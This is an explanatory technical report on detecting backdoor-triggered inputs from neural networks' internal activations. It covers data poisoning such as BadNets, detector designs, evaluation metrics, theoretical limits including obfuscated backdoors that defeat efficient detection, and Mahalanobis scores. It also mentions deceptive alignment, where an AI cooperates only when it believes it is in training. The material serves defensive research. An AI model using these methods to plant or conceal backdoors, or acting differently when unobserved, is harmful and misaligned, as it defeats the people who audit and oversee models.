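# Detecting backdoor-triggered inputs from a model's internal activations

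## Backdoors, triggered inputs and how a runtime detector is built

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model. It appears only when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. On all other inputs the model behaves normally. Runtime detectors try to catch the trigger while the model is in use. They read the numbers the model computes internally for each input, compare them with those for known clean inputs, and raise an alarm when the difference is too large.

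Most of the evidence about such defences comes from image classifiers, usually small ones, which sort pictures into a fixed list of classes. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences of every kind. Over 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, datasets of handwritten digits and everyday objects in images about 30 pixels wide. Only about 58% considered an adaptive attack, one designed with the defence in mind.

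In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a network to classify US road signs as stop signs, speed limits or warnings, and planted a backdoor that made it classify a stop sign as a speed limit when the sign carried a yellow square the size of a Post-it note. The network misclassified 90.3% of stop signs with the square. Its accuracy on clean images averaged 89.3% over the three classes, against 90.0% for a network trained without the backdoor, so tests on ordinary photographs would have given a buyer little reason to reject it. Gu and colleagues also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labelled the photograph a speed limit with 95% confidence.

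### How poisoned samples plant a backdoor

Gu and colleagues left the design of the network alone and changed only its training data. They made copies of stop-sign pictures, pasted the yellow square on to them, relabelled them "speed limit" and added them to the training set. Training examples that an attacker has altered are poisoned samples, and the class to which the backdoor sends triggered inputs (here, speed limit) is the target class. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *The "Beatrix" Resurrections*, write the pasting as

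x′ = x · (1 − m) + p · m

where x is the clean picture, p the trigger pattern and m a mask that is 1 where the sticker goes and 0 elsewhere.

*Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) explains why training on these pictures produces a backdoor. A poisoned sample has the wrong label for its content, so the trigger is the only thing in the picture that goes with the label. The trigger is also easy to learn, and the network comes to rely on it for these pictures. The network still learns the right answer for stop signs without a sticker from the many untouched ones in the training set. The attacker needs few poisoned samples. Abad and colleagues found that the most common poisoning rates in the literature were 1% and 5% of the training set.

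In a clean-label attack, the poisoned samples keep their correct labels. According to NIST (2025), the US standards institute, this usually takes more poisoned samples but is more realistic, since many attackers have no control over labelling. An attacker with access to the finished model can also edit its weights directly, and then there may be no poisoned samples to find. Backdoor attacks differ from ordinary adversarial examples, where nobody has tampered with the model and the attacker finds a change to a particular input that misleads it.

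### Universal, source-specific and dynamic triggers

A universal trigger works on every input, while a source-specific trigger works only on inputs from certain original classes. If the yellow square were universal, it would make the model classify both stop signs and warning signs as speed limits. If it were specific to stop signs, it would not affect warning signs. Gu and colleagues poisoned only stop signs in this experiment and reported the square's effect only on stop signs, so we can't tell from their results which kind of trigger they built.

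Dynamic triggers vary from input to input. The attacker trains a second network that looks at a picture and generates a pattern for it, and the pattern made for one stop sign has no effect on another. To get this exclusivity the attacker also trains the classifier on pictures that carry some other picture's trigger and keep their true label. Ma and colleagues reproduced an attack of this type on GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs in 43 classes. Pictures with their own trigger went to the target class 99.7% of the time; pictures with a borrowed trigger got their correct class 96.1% of the time. (The word has a looser use as well: NIST applies "dynamic" to a trigger that merely changes its place in the picture.)

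A defence that works on one type of trigger can fail badly on another. STRIP, a runtime detector that looks only at the model's outputs, blends the incoming picture with other pictures and flags it if the prediction hardly changes. This approach suits triggers that control the prediction whatever else is in the picture. A dynamic trigger stops working once the picture under it changes, and in GTSRB tests by Ma and colleagues, STRIP caught 86.7% of inputs with universal triggers but only 23.0% of those with dynamic ones. NIST notes that most backdoor mitigations assume a fixed trigger pattern.

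### Layers, channels and activations

A neural network computes its answer in stages, the layers. Each layer takes the numbers from the layer before, forms weighted sums of them and passes each sum through a simple non-linear function:

aᵢ = φ(wᵢaᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ)

Here a₀ is the input, w and b are the weights and offsets learned in training, and the list of numbers aᵢ is the layer's activations for that input, also called the latent representation. A final step turns the last layer's activations into a probability for each class.

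Image models are often convolutional networks, whose layers arrange their activations in channels. Each channel is a grid of numbers the network computes by sliding one small filter across the whole picture, so it responds to one kind of feature wherever that feature occurs. The digit classifier in *BadNets* takes 784 pixels as input. Its first layer has 16 channels of 24 by 24 numbers, 9,216 in all, and a later layer reduces the picture to 512 numbers, from which the network picks one of ten digits.

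To see how a traffic-sign model reacted to the yellow square that served as its trigger, Gu and colleagues averaged the activations of its last convolutional layer over clean pictures and over triggered ones, then compared the averages. Three groups of neurons were active only when the trigger was present, and the rest hardly reacted to it. Anyone who knew which neurons to watch would have a good detector, but finding them required triggered pictures, which a defender does not have.

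### The defender's position

In the setting that Ma and colleagues describe, which most work on activation-based detection shares, the defender has the model, including the activations of its intermediate layers, and a small reference set of trusted, trigger-free examples. Ma and colleagues used 30 images per class for this set in their main experiments. The defender does not know the trigger or the target class, and may not know whether the model has a backdoor. Inputs arrive one at a time, and the defender must judge each one before anyone acts on the model's answer.

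This excludes customers who can only send images to someone else's model and read its outputs, because they can't see its activations. Assuming access to clean data is less controversial, and Abad and colleagues call that assumption standard in the literature.

*TED++* (2025) describes a sequence of defences in which defenders purify the training data, suppress poison during training, inspect and repair the finished model, and finally check inputs. Checking inputs is most attractive when the earlier defences are unavailable. For example, a firm that bought its traffic-sign model may never see the training set. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) singles out cases where retraining or inspecting the model is impractical.

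Cleaning a training set is easier in one respect than detecting triggered inputs at runtime, because the whole set is available at once and may contain hundreds of poisoned samples that resemble one another. Activation Clustering, an early method, groups the activations of the training examples and looks for a poisoned group, so no single sample has to look odd. NIST adds that this kind of cleaning works better when the poisoned share is fairly large, which makes sense because a larger group is easier to see.

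A runtime detector must judge a single input, such as one stop sign, without a group to compare it with. Methods that adapt group comparison to live use have drawbacks. SCAn, for example, tests whether the activations within a class split into two populations. Ma and colleagues report its developers' estimate that it needs to see roughly 50 triggered images before it detects further ones reliably, by which point the model could have misread dozens of stop signs. SCAn also has to refit part of its statistical model for every new input, which took 13.58 seconds per input in Ma and colleagues' timing test, compared with 0.04 seconds for STRIP.

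### Five steps that the detectors share

Detectors that judge single inputs by their activations differ a good deal in their mathematics and very little in their outline.

1. Choose the layer or layers to read.
2. Turn the activations into features, that is, into a shorter or more telling set of numbers.
3. Compute the same features for the clean reference set and summarise them, usually separately for each class.
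4. Give the new input a score for how far its features depart from the summary for the class that the model has predicted.
5. Compare the score with a threshold, and raise an alarm if it is higher.

In the running example, the model predicts "speed limit" for a stop sign with a yellow square. The detector therefore compares the input's activations with its summary of clean speed-limit signs. Using the predicted class is important because a stop sign with a small sticker might look quite normal against a pool of all clean signs, which contains many stop signs, but is more likely to stand out among speed-limit signs. The defender also doesn't need to know the target class, because the model's own prediction supplies the class to check. The whole scheme depends on latent separability, the property that triggered and clean inputs assigned to the same class have distinguishable activations.

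Beatrix, a detector built by Ma and colleagues, reads one layer and multiplies its channels with one another to get features that measure how strongly pairs of channels are active together. For each class, it records the median and typical spread of every feature over the clean pictures. It scores a new input by adding up how far its features fall outside the ranges these values define. The threshold is a percentile of the clean pictures' scores, such as the 95th.

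Topological Evolution Dynamics (TED) differs at nearly every step. According to *TED-LaST* (2025), TED ranks how close the input lies to samples of its predicted class at each layer, combines the ranks into one list, and trains a single outlier detector on the lists of clean samples from all classes. The predicted class therefore affects the features in step 2, but the summary in step 3 is the same for all classes.

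### Measuring the attack and the detector

The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that the model classifies as the target class, which was 90.3% for the yellow square. It measures the attack without a detector. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines it over the whole test set, which, read literally, includes pictures that already belong to the target class. With three equally common classes, a sticker with no effect would then have a success rate of about a third. Gu and colleagues avoided this by counting only stop signs.

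Suppose a tester runs 4,000 pictures through the detector, half of them triggered, the same mix Ma and colleagues used. The counts below are invented.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggered inputs | 1,800 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Clean inputs | 100 | 1,900 | 2,000 |

The true positive rate, or recall, is the share of triggered inputs that the detector flags, here 1,800 of 2,000, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of clean inputs that it flags, 100 of 2,000, or 5%. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, 1,800 of 1,900, or 94.7%. F1 is twice the product of precision and recall, divided by their sum, which is 92.3% here.

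Precision and F1 are high in this table mainly because half the inputs carry a trigger. Suppose the same detector runs in a car that passes 10,000 signs, ten of them with the sticker. It catches nine of the ten but also raises about 500 false alarms, 5% of the 9,990 clean signs, so precision drops to 1.8%. The true and false positive rates don't depend on the share of inputs that carry a trigger, which is why results should include both rates.

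Published results sometimes omit the false positive rate, so the reader has to calculate it. Against universal triggers on GTSRB, Ma and colleagues report a recall of 99.8%, a precision of 96.4% and an F1 of 98.1% for Beatrix. On 2,000 triggered and 2,000 clean inputs, that implies around 75 false alarms, or a false positive rate of about 3.7%. At that rate, the 10,000 signs would produce some 370 false alarms, with only ten triggered signs among them. In another test, with reflections as the trigger and the 30 km/h sign as the target class, they report the rates directly. Beatrix caught 99.99% of triggered inputs at a false positive rate of 5%, and 98.50% at 1%. The stricter threshold therefore removes four in five false alarms but misses about 1.5 more triggered signs in every hundred.

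AUROC doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen triggered input scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It is useful for comparing scores, but a detector with a high AUROC can still perform poorly at low false positive rates. If 5% of clean inputs score above every triggered input and the rest score below them all, the AUROC is 0.95, but the detector catches no triggered inputs at a false positive rate of 1%.

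Finally, the model may have no backdoor. Most of the papers that Abad and colleagues surveyed do not discuss what their defence does to such a model. Every alarm a runtime detector raises on it is false, and the only drawbacks of running the detector are these false alarms and the computing time.

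## Why a trigger can leave a mark in the activations, and what limits its detection

Runtime detectors depend on latent separability, but most of the early evidence for it comes from work on cleaning training sets. *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) defines the property for that setting, using the last layer of activations, from which a final linear step picks the class. Latent separability holds if the poisoned and clean samples labelled with the target class form separate clusters in that layer, while the samples of any other class form a single cluster. In the traffic-sign example, the training images labelled "speed limit" would form one cluster of real speed-limit signs and another of stop signs with a yellow square.

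### Why the clusters form

Qi and colleagues offer two explanations, both of which they call heuristic. One is that the trigger has to outweigh the rest of the picture. A stop sign with a sticker still has the octagon and the word "STOP", which push the model towards the right answer. The final step adds up weighted activations, so the trigger must contribute more towards "speed limit" than those features contribute towards "stop". Clean speed-limit signs have no stop-sign features to outweigh, so this strong signal appears only in the poisoned samples.

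The other explanation is that the model uses the yellow square as a shortcut, unconnected to the shapes and digits that identify real speed-limit signs. The model in effect learns two unrelated tasks with the same answer, and nothing in training rewards it for giving both kinds of picture similar activations. A theoretical result in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) fits this explanation. In a simplified setting with normally distributed data, a trigger that overlaps with the clean signal affects even a classifier trained without poisoned data, so a trigger that works only because of poisoning must be unrelated to that signal.

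Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, put more weight on the activations that remain from the original class. A backdoored model must still tell clean stop signs from speed limit signs, so a stop sign with a sticker should keep some of the activations of a stop sign. A pure shortcut would ignore everything except the sticker. When Chen and colleagues poisoned a digit classifier with 4s, 5s and 6s and plotted the activations, the poisoned samples lay together, as expected from a shortcut, but also close to clean images of their original classes. The activations probably reflect both the shortcut and the original class.

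### Evidence from poisoned training sets

In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) poisoned CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images in each of its ten classes. In each experiment, they took 250 or 500 images from one class, such as aeroplanes, marked them with a single pixel, an X or an L, and added them to the training set with the label of another class, such as birds.

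To find the poisoned samples again, they computed the activations R(xᵢ) of every training image in a class and subtracted the class average R̄. They then found the direction v along which the results varied most, known as the top singular direction. Each image's score is its squared position along that direction:

τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̄) · v)²

The method removes the images with the highest scores and then retrains the model. It removes 1.5 times as many images as the defender thinks the attacker could have poisoned, so it always discards some clean ones. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) still uses nearly the same score but doesn't square it.

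Why should v point towards the poisoned samples? Suppose they make up a share ε of the class, and their average activation differs from the clean average by a vector Δ. The covariance matrix of the whole class, which records how much the activations vary in each direction, is then

Σ = (1 − ε)Σ_clean + εΣ_poisoned + ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ

The last term adds variance only along Δ. If it is large enough, it turns the top singular direction towards Δ. In one of the experiments, adding poisoned plane images to the bird class raised the largest singular value from 1,194 to 1,613, but raised the second largest only from 1,116 to 1,207.

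Tran and colleagues prove that the method separates the two groups if ‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε, where σ² is an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. With 5% of the class poisoned (ε = 0.05), this guarantee requires the averages to be about 11σ apart, and with 10%, about 7.7σ. The condition is sufficient but its constants are loose, so smaller gaps may be enough, but it shows how much the method benefits from having many poisoned samples.

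Tran and colleagues ran 18 ResNet experiments on the ordinary ten classes, with 250 poisoned images in each. In twelve, the backdoor worked on at least 90% of triggered test images, and the method left at most one poisoned image in the training set. In the other six, where the backdoor was weaker, it left between 1 and 57. The experiment with 57 left had the weakest backdoor, with a success rate of 74.2%. Retraining still cut that rate to 2.0%, close to the 1.2% of a network trained without poisoned images. This pattern is consistent with a strong trigger signal causing the separation, though they did not vary the strength on purpose.

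Chen and colleagues used a simpler procedure, activation clustering. They collected the last hidden layer's activations for all training samples that the model put in a given class, compressed them to ten numbers per sample, and divided them into two groups with k-means, a standard algorithm that assigns each point to the nearest of k centres. One test used the stop sign with a Post-it note, in a dataset of US signs with five classes. The two groups matched the poisoned and clean samples exactly, both when 15% of the class was poisoned and when 33% was. They could not plant this backdoor with 10% or less, so the test provides little evidence about sparse poisoning.

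K-means always returns two groups, even for a clean class, so the defender has to decide whether the split indicates poisoning. Chen and colleagues tried the silhouette score, which measures how much closer points lie to their own group than to the other. For speed-limit signs it was 0.13 with poison and 0.11 without. For warning signs it was 0.09 in both cases, even though the groups were correct. A slower check worked better. They removed one group, trained a new model on the rest and used it to classify the removed images. The new model classified 45% of the removed "speed limit" images as stop signs and none as speed limits.

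Clusters do not always form. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports that single-pixel triggers on CIFAR-10 do not separate well in feature space. Tran and colleagues' successful tests included single-pixel triggers, so the result seems to depend on the statistic as well as the trigger. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports that, for triggers found in models nobody had poisoned, activation clustering could not distinguish image sets containing the triggers from clean sets. Both of Qi and colleagues' explanations apply to models trained on poisoned samples, so this is less surprising than it sounds. Abbasi and colleagues' survey describes spectral and activation filters as effective against many patch-style poisons, but warns that many classical defences work poorly against triggers that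 depend on the input.

### A cluster is not the same as an outlier

All of these methods test whether poisoned samples form a group. A runtime detector instead needs a single triggered input to have activations that are unusual for clean inputs of its predicted class. Papers often treat these as one property, but either can hold without the other.

A single activation's values for clean speed-limit signs might be spread evenly between 0 and 10. If all the poisoned samples have values between 4.9 and 5.1, a histogram of the training set shows a spike that a clustering method could find. But a detector based only on the clean range would not flag a new input with the value 5.0. If the poisoned samples are instead scattered thinly between 20 and 100, they hardly form a cluster, but the detector can flag any one of them with confidence.

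The result of a clustering experiment does not show whether a runtime detector will work, in part because the trigger may differ between training and use. Qi and colleagues built attacks that suppress the clusters, partly by putting weaker triggers on the training samples than on the inputs used in the later attack.

### The total variation limit

How well could any detector do with a single input? Let P be the distribution of activations for clean inputs that the model assigns to a class, and Q the distribution for triggered inputs that it assigns to the same class. A detector flags some set A of activation values. Its true positive rate is Q(A), the probability that a triggered input falls in A, and its false positive rate is P(A). Therefore

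true positive rate − false positive rate = Q(A) − P(A) ≤ TV(P, Q)

The right-hand side is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one set. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. The inequality holds because A is one of those sets. It applies to detectors of any complexity, including randomized ones, which average over several such sets. *On the Privacy Properties of GAN-generated Samples* (2022) uses the same inequality for a privacy problem and interprets it geometrically. When the best achievable true positive rate is plotted against the false positive rate, the total variation distance is the curve's greatest height above the diagonal.

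Suppose a detector reads one activation with four levels, and that inputs classified as speed limits are distributed as follows. The numbers are invented.

| Activation | Clean inputs | Triggered inputs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 60% | 10% | −50 points |
| Medium | 25% | 20% | −5 points |
| High | 10% | 30% | +20 points |
| Very high | 5% | 40% | +35 points |

The best set of levels to flag contains those more common among triggered inputs than clean ones, here high and very high. The detector catches 70% of triggered inputs and flags 15% of clean ones, and the difference, 0.55, is the total variation distance (TV). Adding "medium" would catch another 20% of triggered inputs but flag another 25% of clean ones. If half the inputs carry triggers, the detector without "medium" is wrong 22.5% of the time, which matches the minimum error of ½ − ½TV that Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues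 (2024) derive in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*.

A defender who can tolerate only 5% false positives must flag "very high" alone, which catches 40% of triggered inputs. The inequality sets an upper limit of 60% at that false-positive rate, but a detector may not reach the limit at every threshold. The inequality also caps the AUROC at ½ + TV − TV²/2, a formula that appears in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023). Here the cap is about 0.90, while ranking inputs by activation level gives 0.84.

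The same limit also lets us infer a minimum distance between the two distributions from a detector's results. Beatrix caught 98.5% of inputs with reflection triggers at a false positive rate of 1%, so the distance in that test must have been at least 0.975, apart from sampling error. To catch 90% at the same false positive rate, a detector needs a distance of at least 0.89.

A detector can exceed this limit by classifying a group of inputs together. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* shows that if two distributions are a distance δ apart, then sets of n independent samples, each drawn entirely from one distribution, are at least 1 − 2exp(−nδ²/2) apart. For δ = 0.1 and n = 1,000, this is about 0.99. A thousand inputs that were either all clean or all triggered would therefore be easy to classify, even though no detector could achieve a true positive rate more than ten percentage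 points above its false positive rate on a single input. A poisoned training set mixes clean and triggered inputs, so the formula doesn't apply to it directly, but having more inputs helps in a similar way.

A defender needs to know Q to reach the ceiling, but usually does not know it. In the example of the spike between 4.9 and 5.1, a detector that flagged that range would catch every triggered input and flag only 2% of clean ones, reaching the ceiling set by the total variation distance of 0.98. But a defender who has seen only clean data has no reason to pick that range.

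Pichler and colleagues consider a detector that knows the clean distribution exactly, can examine the possibly poisoned training set, and must work against every attack whose poisoned distribution is at least a given distance from the clean one. They show that if the number of possible data points is infinite, such a detector can do no better than guessing in the worst case. For images with the dimensions of CIFAR-10, it would need at least 10³⁶⁹⁷ training samples to reach an error rate of 10% against attacks at a distance of at least 0.999. The problem is similar to that of the spike, but in a vastly larger space. If the attacker draws from a hidden subset of the clean images, one thousandth the size of the whole, the samples look clean until some of them start to repeat.

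The paper extends the result to single test inputs. The result is for the worst case, and the paper acknowledges that detectors work in specific scenarios. It concludes that every detector must rely on some assumption about the attack or the data. The detectors in this report rely on the assumption that the trigger produces activations that clean inputs rarely produce.

### Why later layers can hide a trigger

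The data-processing inequality implies that the total variation distance cannot increase from one layer to the next. Anyone with the earlier activations can compute the later ones and apply any rule designed for the later layer, so the best rule for the earlier layer is at least as good as the best rule for the later one.

For example, suppose a later layer gives the same output for "medium" and "high" in the table above. The merged level holds 35% of clean inputs and 50% of triggered ones, and the distance drops from 0.55 to 0.50. A network could go further and give a stop sign with a sticker exactly the same last-layer activations as a real speed-limit sign. A detector that read only that layer could not find the trigger, even though the yellow square would still be visible in the pixels.

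By this argument the raw pixels are always at least as informative as any layer, but in practice it is hard to find a trigger in them. A rule that checked the right pixel for the right colour would detect Tran and colleagues' single-pixel trigger almost perfectly, but a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, and the defender doesn't know which of them matter. The rest of the picture varies so much between clean images that it hides the trigger. Tran and colleagues tried their method directly on the pixels and found the signal too weak, even after they switched off the random shifts and flips that would have moved the trigger around. On handwritten digits with 10% of each class poisoned, Chen and colleagues found that clustering raw pixels was 58.6% accurate, against 99.97% for activations. With 33% poisoned, the accuracy for raw pixels rose to 90.8%.

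Training makes the trigger's effect larger relative to other variation. It amplifies features that help to predict the label, which in a poisoned training set include the trigger, and dampens lighting, background and other variation that doesn't help. Total variation distance doesn't reflect this change, because it assumes the best possible detection rule. But a defender with 30 clean images per class can estimate only simple statistics, such as an average and a spread, and detection with these depends heavily on how large the trigger's shift is relative to the spread. The two pixel comparisons use whole training sets, so they support this only indirectly for single inputs.

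The layer that gives the clearest signal varies with the attack. Chen and colleagues got their best results on digits from the last hidden layer alone. *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks by Layer-wise Feature Analysis* (2023) found that the difference between poisoned and clean samples tends to peak at a "critical layer", at or near the layer that contributes most to assigning clean samples to their true class. A defender can locate the critical layer using only clean samples. *Kill it with FIRE* (2026) relies on the same finding that an earlier layer may separate poisoned from clean samples better than the last.

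*Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) measured the cosine similarity between the activations of triggered inputs from other classes and those of clean images of the target class. For most attacks, the similarity was lower in deep layers than in early ones, which makes deep layers the better choice for detection. The exceptions were Bpp, which reduces the number of colours in an image, and an attack with dynamic triggers. *FLARE* (2024) studied attacks that send each class to a different target. When the triggers were stickers, poisoned and clean samples separated visibly in layers 6 and 10 but less clearly in later layers. With WaNet, which warps the image slightly, they did not separate clearly in most layers. The *FLARE* observations come from two-dimensional plots of 2,000 training samples, and groups that overlap in such a plot may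 still be separable in the full activations.

### A theory of when detection is possible

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, ask when a defender can detect triggered inputs. They focus on runtime detection because earlier cryptographic work had shown how to build backdoors that nobody can feasibly find by inspecting the model alone. They answer this question using a game about a class F of functions that map n-bit strings to 0 or 1.

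1. The attacker chooses a distribution D of ordinary inputs and a clean function f from F.
2. The trigger x* is a random draw from D.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from F. It must give a different answer from f on x*, but it may differ from f on at most a share ε of inputs from D.
4. The defender receives either f with a fresh random input, or f* with x*, each half of the time, and must decide which.

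The defender gets a complete description of the function and can draw more examples from D. F is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if a single defender strategy wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker, including attackers who know the strategy.

The defender can win this game because the trigger is drawn at random in step 2. If the attacker knew x* from the start, they could choose a "clean" function that already treated x* as an exception, then make the "backdoored" function by moving the exception somewhere else, and the two cases would look alike to the defender. The random draw also makes the trigger an ordinary input. Unlike a yellow square on a stop sign, it doesn't look unusual, so the defender has to rely entirely on how the function treats it.

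The main theorem gives the highest confidence that a defender with unlimited computing time can achieve. It depends on the VC dimension d of F, which is the largest number of inputs for which F contains a function for every possible pattern of answers. The highest achievable confidence is the larger of ½ and 1 minus a constant multiple of dε. Detection is therefore reliable only when the backdoor changes the function's answers on far fewer than one in d ordinary inputs.

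Suppose ε is one in a thousand. To win, the defender labels about 200 random inputs with the function they received, learns a new function from those labels and runs it on the suspicious input. They repeat this many times with new samples and raise an alarm if most of the new functions disagree with the original on that input. A sample of 200 has at most about a one in five chance of including any point where f and f* differ, so most of the new functions are learned from samples that contain no trace of the backdoor. If ε is small compared with 1/d, 200 inputs are also enough to learn the rest of the function well.

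This learning procedure takes exponential time, and the results change when the defender has to be efficient. Christiano and colleagues show that if an efficient algorithm can learn the functions in F from examples, an efficient defence exists. The reverse is false, at least in a model of computation where programs can consult a shared random function. For Boolean circuits of polynomial size, no efficient defence exists, given standard cryptographic assumptions. In their proof, the attacker scrambles the circuit so that an efficient defender who inspects every gate still does essentially no better than guessing whether its answer on a given input was changed. Large enough neural networks can imitate such circuits, so an efficient defender can't guarantee detection by reading every activation either.

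One case in the theory is closer to activation-based detection. For decision trees of limited size and uniformly random inputs, the defender only has to follow the suspicious input down the tree and flag it if it ends at a very deep leaf. Random inputs rarely reach such a leaf, but an attacker who wants to change the tree's output on very few inputs has to use one. Christiano and colleagues call such defences mechanistic because they use information about how the function computed its output.

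The same paper also gives an example where a similar method, looking for gates that receive unusual combinations of inputs, fails to find a trigger in a logical formula. An attacker can write a formula with a backdoor that only one input triggers, yet in which every gate receives each possible combination at least one time in eight on random inputs. The trigger then causes nothing unusual at any individual gate. A detector that checks activations one at a time, or in a few fixed combinations, could have the same weakness.

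This game differs greatly from real attacks on trained image classifiers. A real attacker chooses the trigger and wants it to work on many inputs, whereas the theorem covers a random trigger on one input. The limit on ε is also very strict for large models. A network's VC dimension generally grows with its number of weights, so in a network with millions of weights, the backdoor could change the output on far fewer than one in a million clean inputs. Gu and colleagues' backdoored and clean traffic-sign networks differed by 0.7 points in average accuracy, so they must have disagreed on at least about 0.7% of clean signs. The theorem gives no useful guarantee for these networks. Practical detectors may still work on them, because a yellow square is a much cruder trigger than the theory allows for.

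The impossibility result is probably too pessimistic for attackers who can only poison data, since they have no direct way to scramble the network. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their construction, although a trained network may be hard to interpret in a looser sense. They are interested in deceptive alignment, in which an AI system might learn to cooperate when it sees signs that it is in training and to stop cooperating otherwise. They point out that the trigger isn't chosen at random in that case either. They suggest giving the defender more information about how the model was produced, since a defender with the original secret key in their circuit example could easily find the trigger. But a firm that buys a finished traffic-sign model may not have such information.

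## Distance from a class average: Mahalanobis scores and Gaussian models

A simple method averages the clean activations for each class, then scores a new input by its distance from the average of the class the model predicts. If the model classifies a stop sign with a yellow square as a speed-limit sign, the input gets a high score if its activations lie far from the speed-limit average. But some activations vary a lot between clean inputs and others hardly vary, so the same distance can be ordinary in one direction and very unusual in another.

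Suppose a layer has two activations, which vary independently over clean speed-limit signs with averages of 0 and variances of 4 and 0.25. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both at a Euclidean distance of 2 from the average. The first activation has a standard deviation of 2, so a value of 2 is common. The second has a standard deviation of 0.5, so a value of 2 is four standard deviations out. The Mahalanobis distance takes this into account:

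d(x) = √((r − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (r − μ))

Here r is the list of activations for input x, μ is the class average, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which contains the variance of each activation and the covariance of each pair. The two points have Mahalanobis distances of 1 and 4, so their squared distances are 1 and 16. If clean activations follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution, the squared distance follows a chi-square distribution, and with two activations 95% of clean inputs have a squared distance below 5.99. A detector that uses 5.99 as its threshold passes the first point and flags the second.

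The formula also accounts for correlations. Suppose both activations have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, so they usually rise and fall together. The squared distance is then about 1.05 for the point (1, 1) but 20 for (1, −1), although neither value is unusual by itself. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) applies the distance to a language model's internal features because they have unequal variances and strong correlations.

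### From a distance to a detector

In *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) used Mahalanobis distance to build a detector that works with an already trained classifier. They designed it to detect adversarial examples and out-of-distribution inputs, not backdoors. Out-of-distribution inputs come from a different source than the training data, such as a photograph of a house number given to a model that classifies animals and vehicles.

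The detector computes an average μ_c for each class c, but a single covariance matrix for all of them:

Σ = (1/N) Σ_c Σ_{i in class c} (rᵢ − μ_c)(rᵢ − μ_c)ᵀ

The Σ signs on the right are sums, and N is the total number of samples. Subtracting each sample's own class average before pooling keeps differences between classes from counting as variation. The detector scores a new input by its squared Mahalanobis distance from the nearest class average and flags the input if that distance is too large.

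Lee and colleagues justify the shared covariance by comparing this model with the network's final step. If every class is normally distributed with the same covariance, the log-odds between two equally common classes are half the difference between the input's squared distances from the two class averages. The term rᵀΣ⁻¹r appears in both distances and cancels, leaving a linear function of the activations. The network's final step also computes linear functions, so the two classifiers have the same form. This doesn't prove that the activations are normal, because other distributions can also lead to linear log-odds.

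As a check, Lee and colleagues classified images by their nearest class average in Mahalanobis distance and found about the same accuracy as the network's own predictions on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a set of house-number images. So the class averages and shared covariance retain most of the information the network uses to tell classes apart. This result doesn't establish how often a detector would raise false alarms, because those depend on the least typical clean inputs of each class, while accuracy depends mainly on the boundaries between classes.

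The detector can also use several layers. It computes averages, a covariance and a score M_ℓ for each layer ℓ, then adds the scores with weights α_ℓ. In a test with CIFAR-10 as the normal data and house numbers as the abnormal data, using only the last layer, the detector caught 54.5% of house numbers at a false positive rate of 5%. Combining layers raised this to 91.5%. Also changing each input slightly before scoring, to bring it closer to its nearest class, raised the rate to 96.4%.

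Lee and colleagues chose the weights by training a logistic regression on validation samples, which can't include triggered inputs if the defender has never seen the trigger. They report that settings tuned on one simple adversarial attack also worked on more complex ones, and that settings tuned without abnormal data performed well too. It is unclear whether either result would hold for triggers, which can affect different layers.

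For detecting backdoors, the distance from the predicted class's average is a better score than the distance from the nearest class average. In an early layer, a stop sign with a yellow square may still be nearest to the "stop" average, which gives it a low nearest-class score even though the model goes on to predict "speed limit". The choice probably matters less in the last layer, where the model usually predicts the class with the nearest average.

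### Tests on triggered inputs

Fu, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2022), in *An Upper Bound for the Distribution Overlap Index and Its Applications*, tested a Mahalanobis detector as a baseline for their own method. They used backdoored networks trained on five image datasets, including MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, with triggers that ranged from simple patches to image warping and invisible patterns specific to each image. Every detector received ten clean images per class. These are the averages over datasets and triggers:

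| Detector | Triggered inputs caught at 5% false positives | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues' method | 89.4% | 0.967 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 57.0% | 0.759 |
| STRIP | 39.6% | 0.703 |
| GEM, a score based on Gaussian mixtures | 91.6% | 0.581 |

The Mahalanobis detector did better than chance but missed more than two in five triggered inputs. In the same paper, also with ten images per class, its average AUROC for out-of-distribution inputs was 0.905 on CIFAR-10 and 0.849 on CIFAR-100. Triggered inputs seem harder for it to detect, though the two experiments used different networks and datasets.

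The figures for GEM can't both be right if they cover the same attacks. A detector that catches 91.6% of triggered inputs at a false positive rate of 5% must have an AUROC of at least 0.95 × 0.916, or 0.87. Fu and colleagues mention that methods inverting a covariance matrix sometimes returned errors, because some activations were linear combinations of others. Missing or failed runs could explain the mismatch, and might affect the Mahalanobis average too, so I would treat 57% as approximate.

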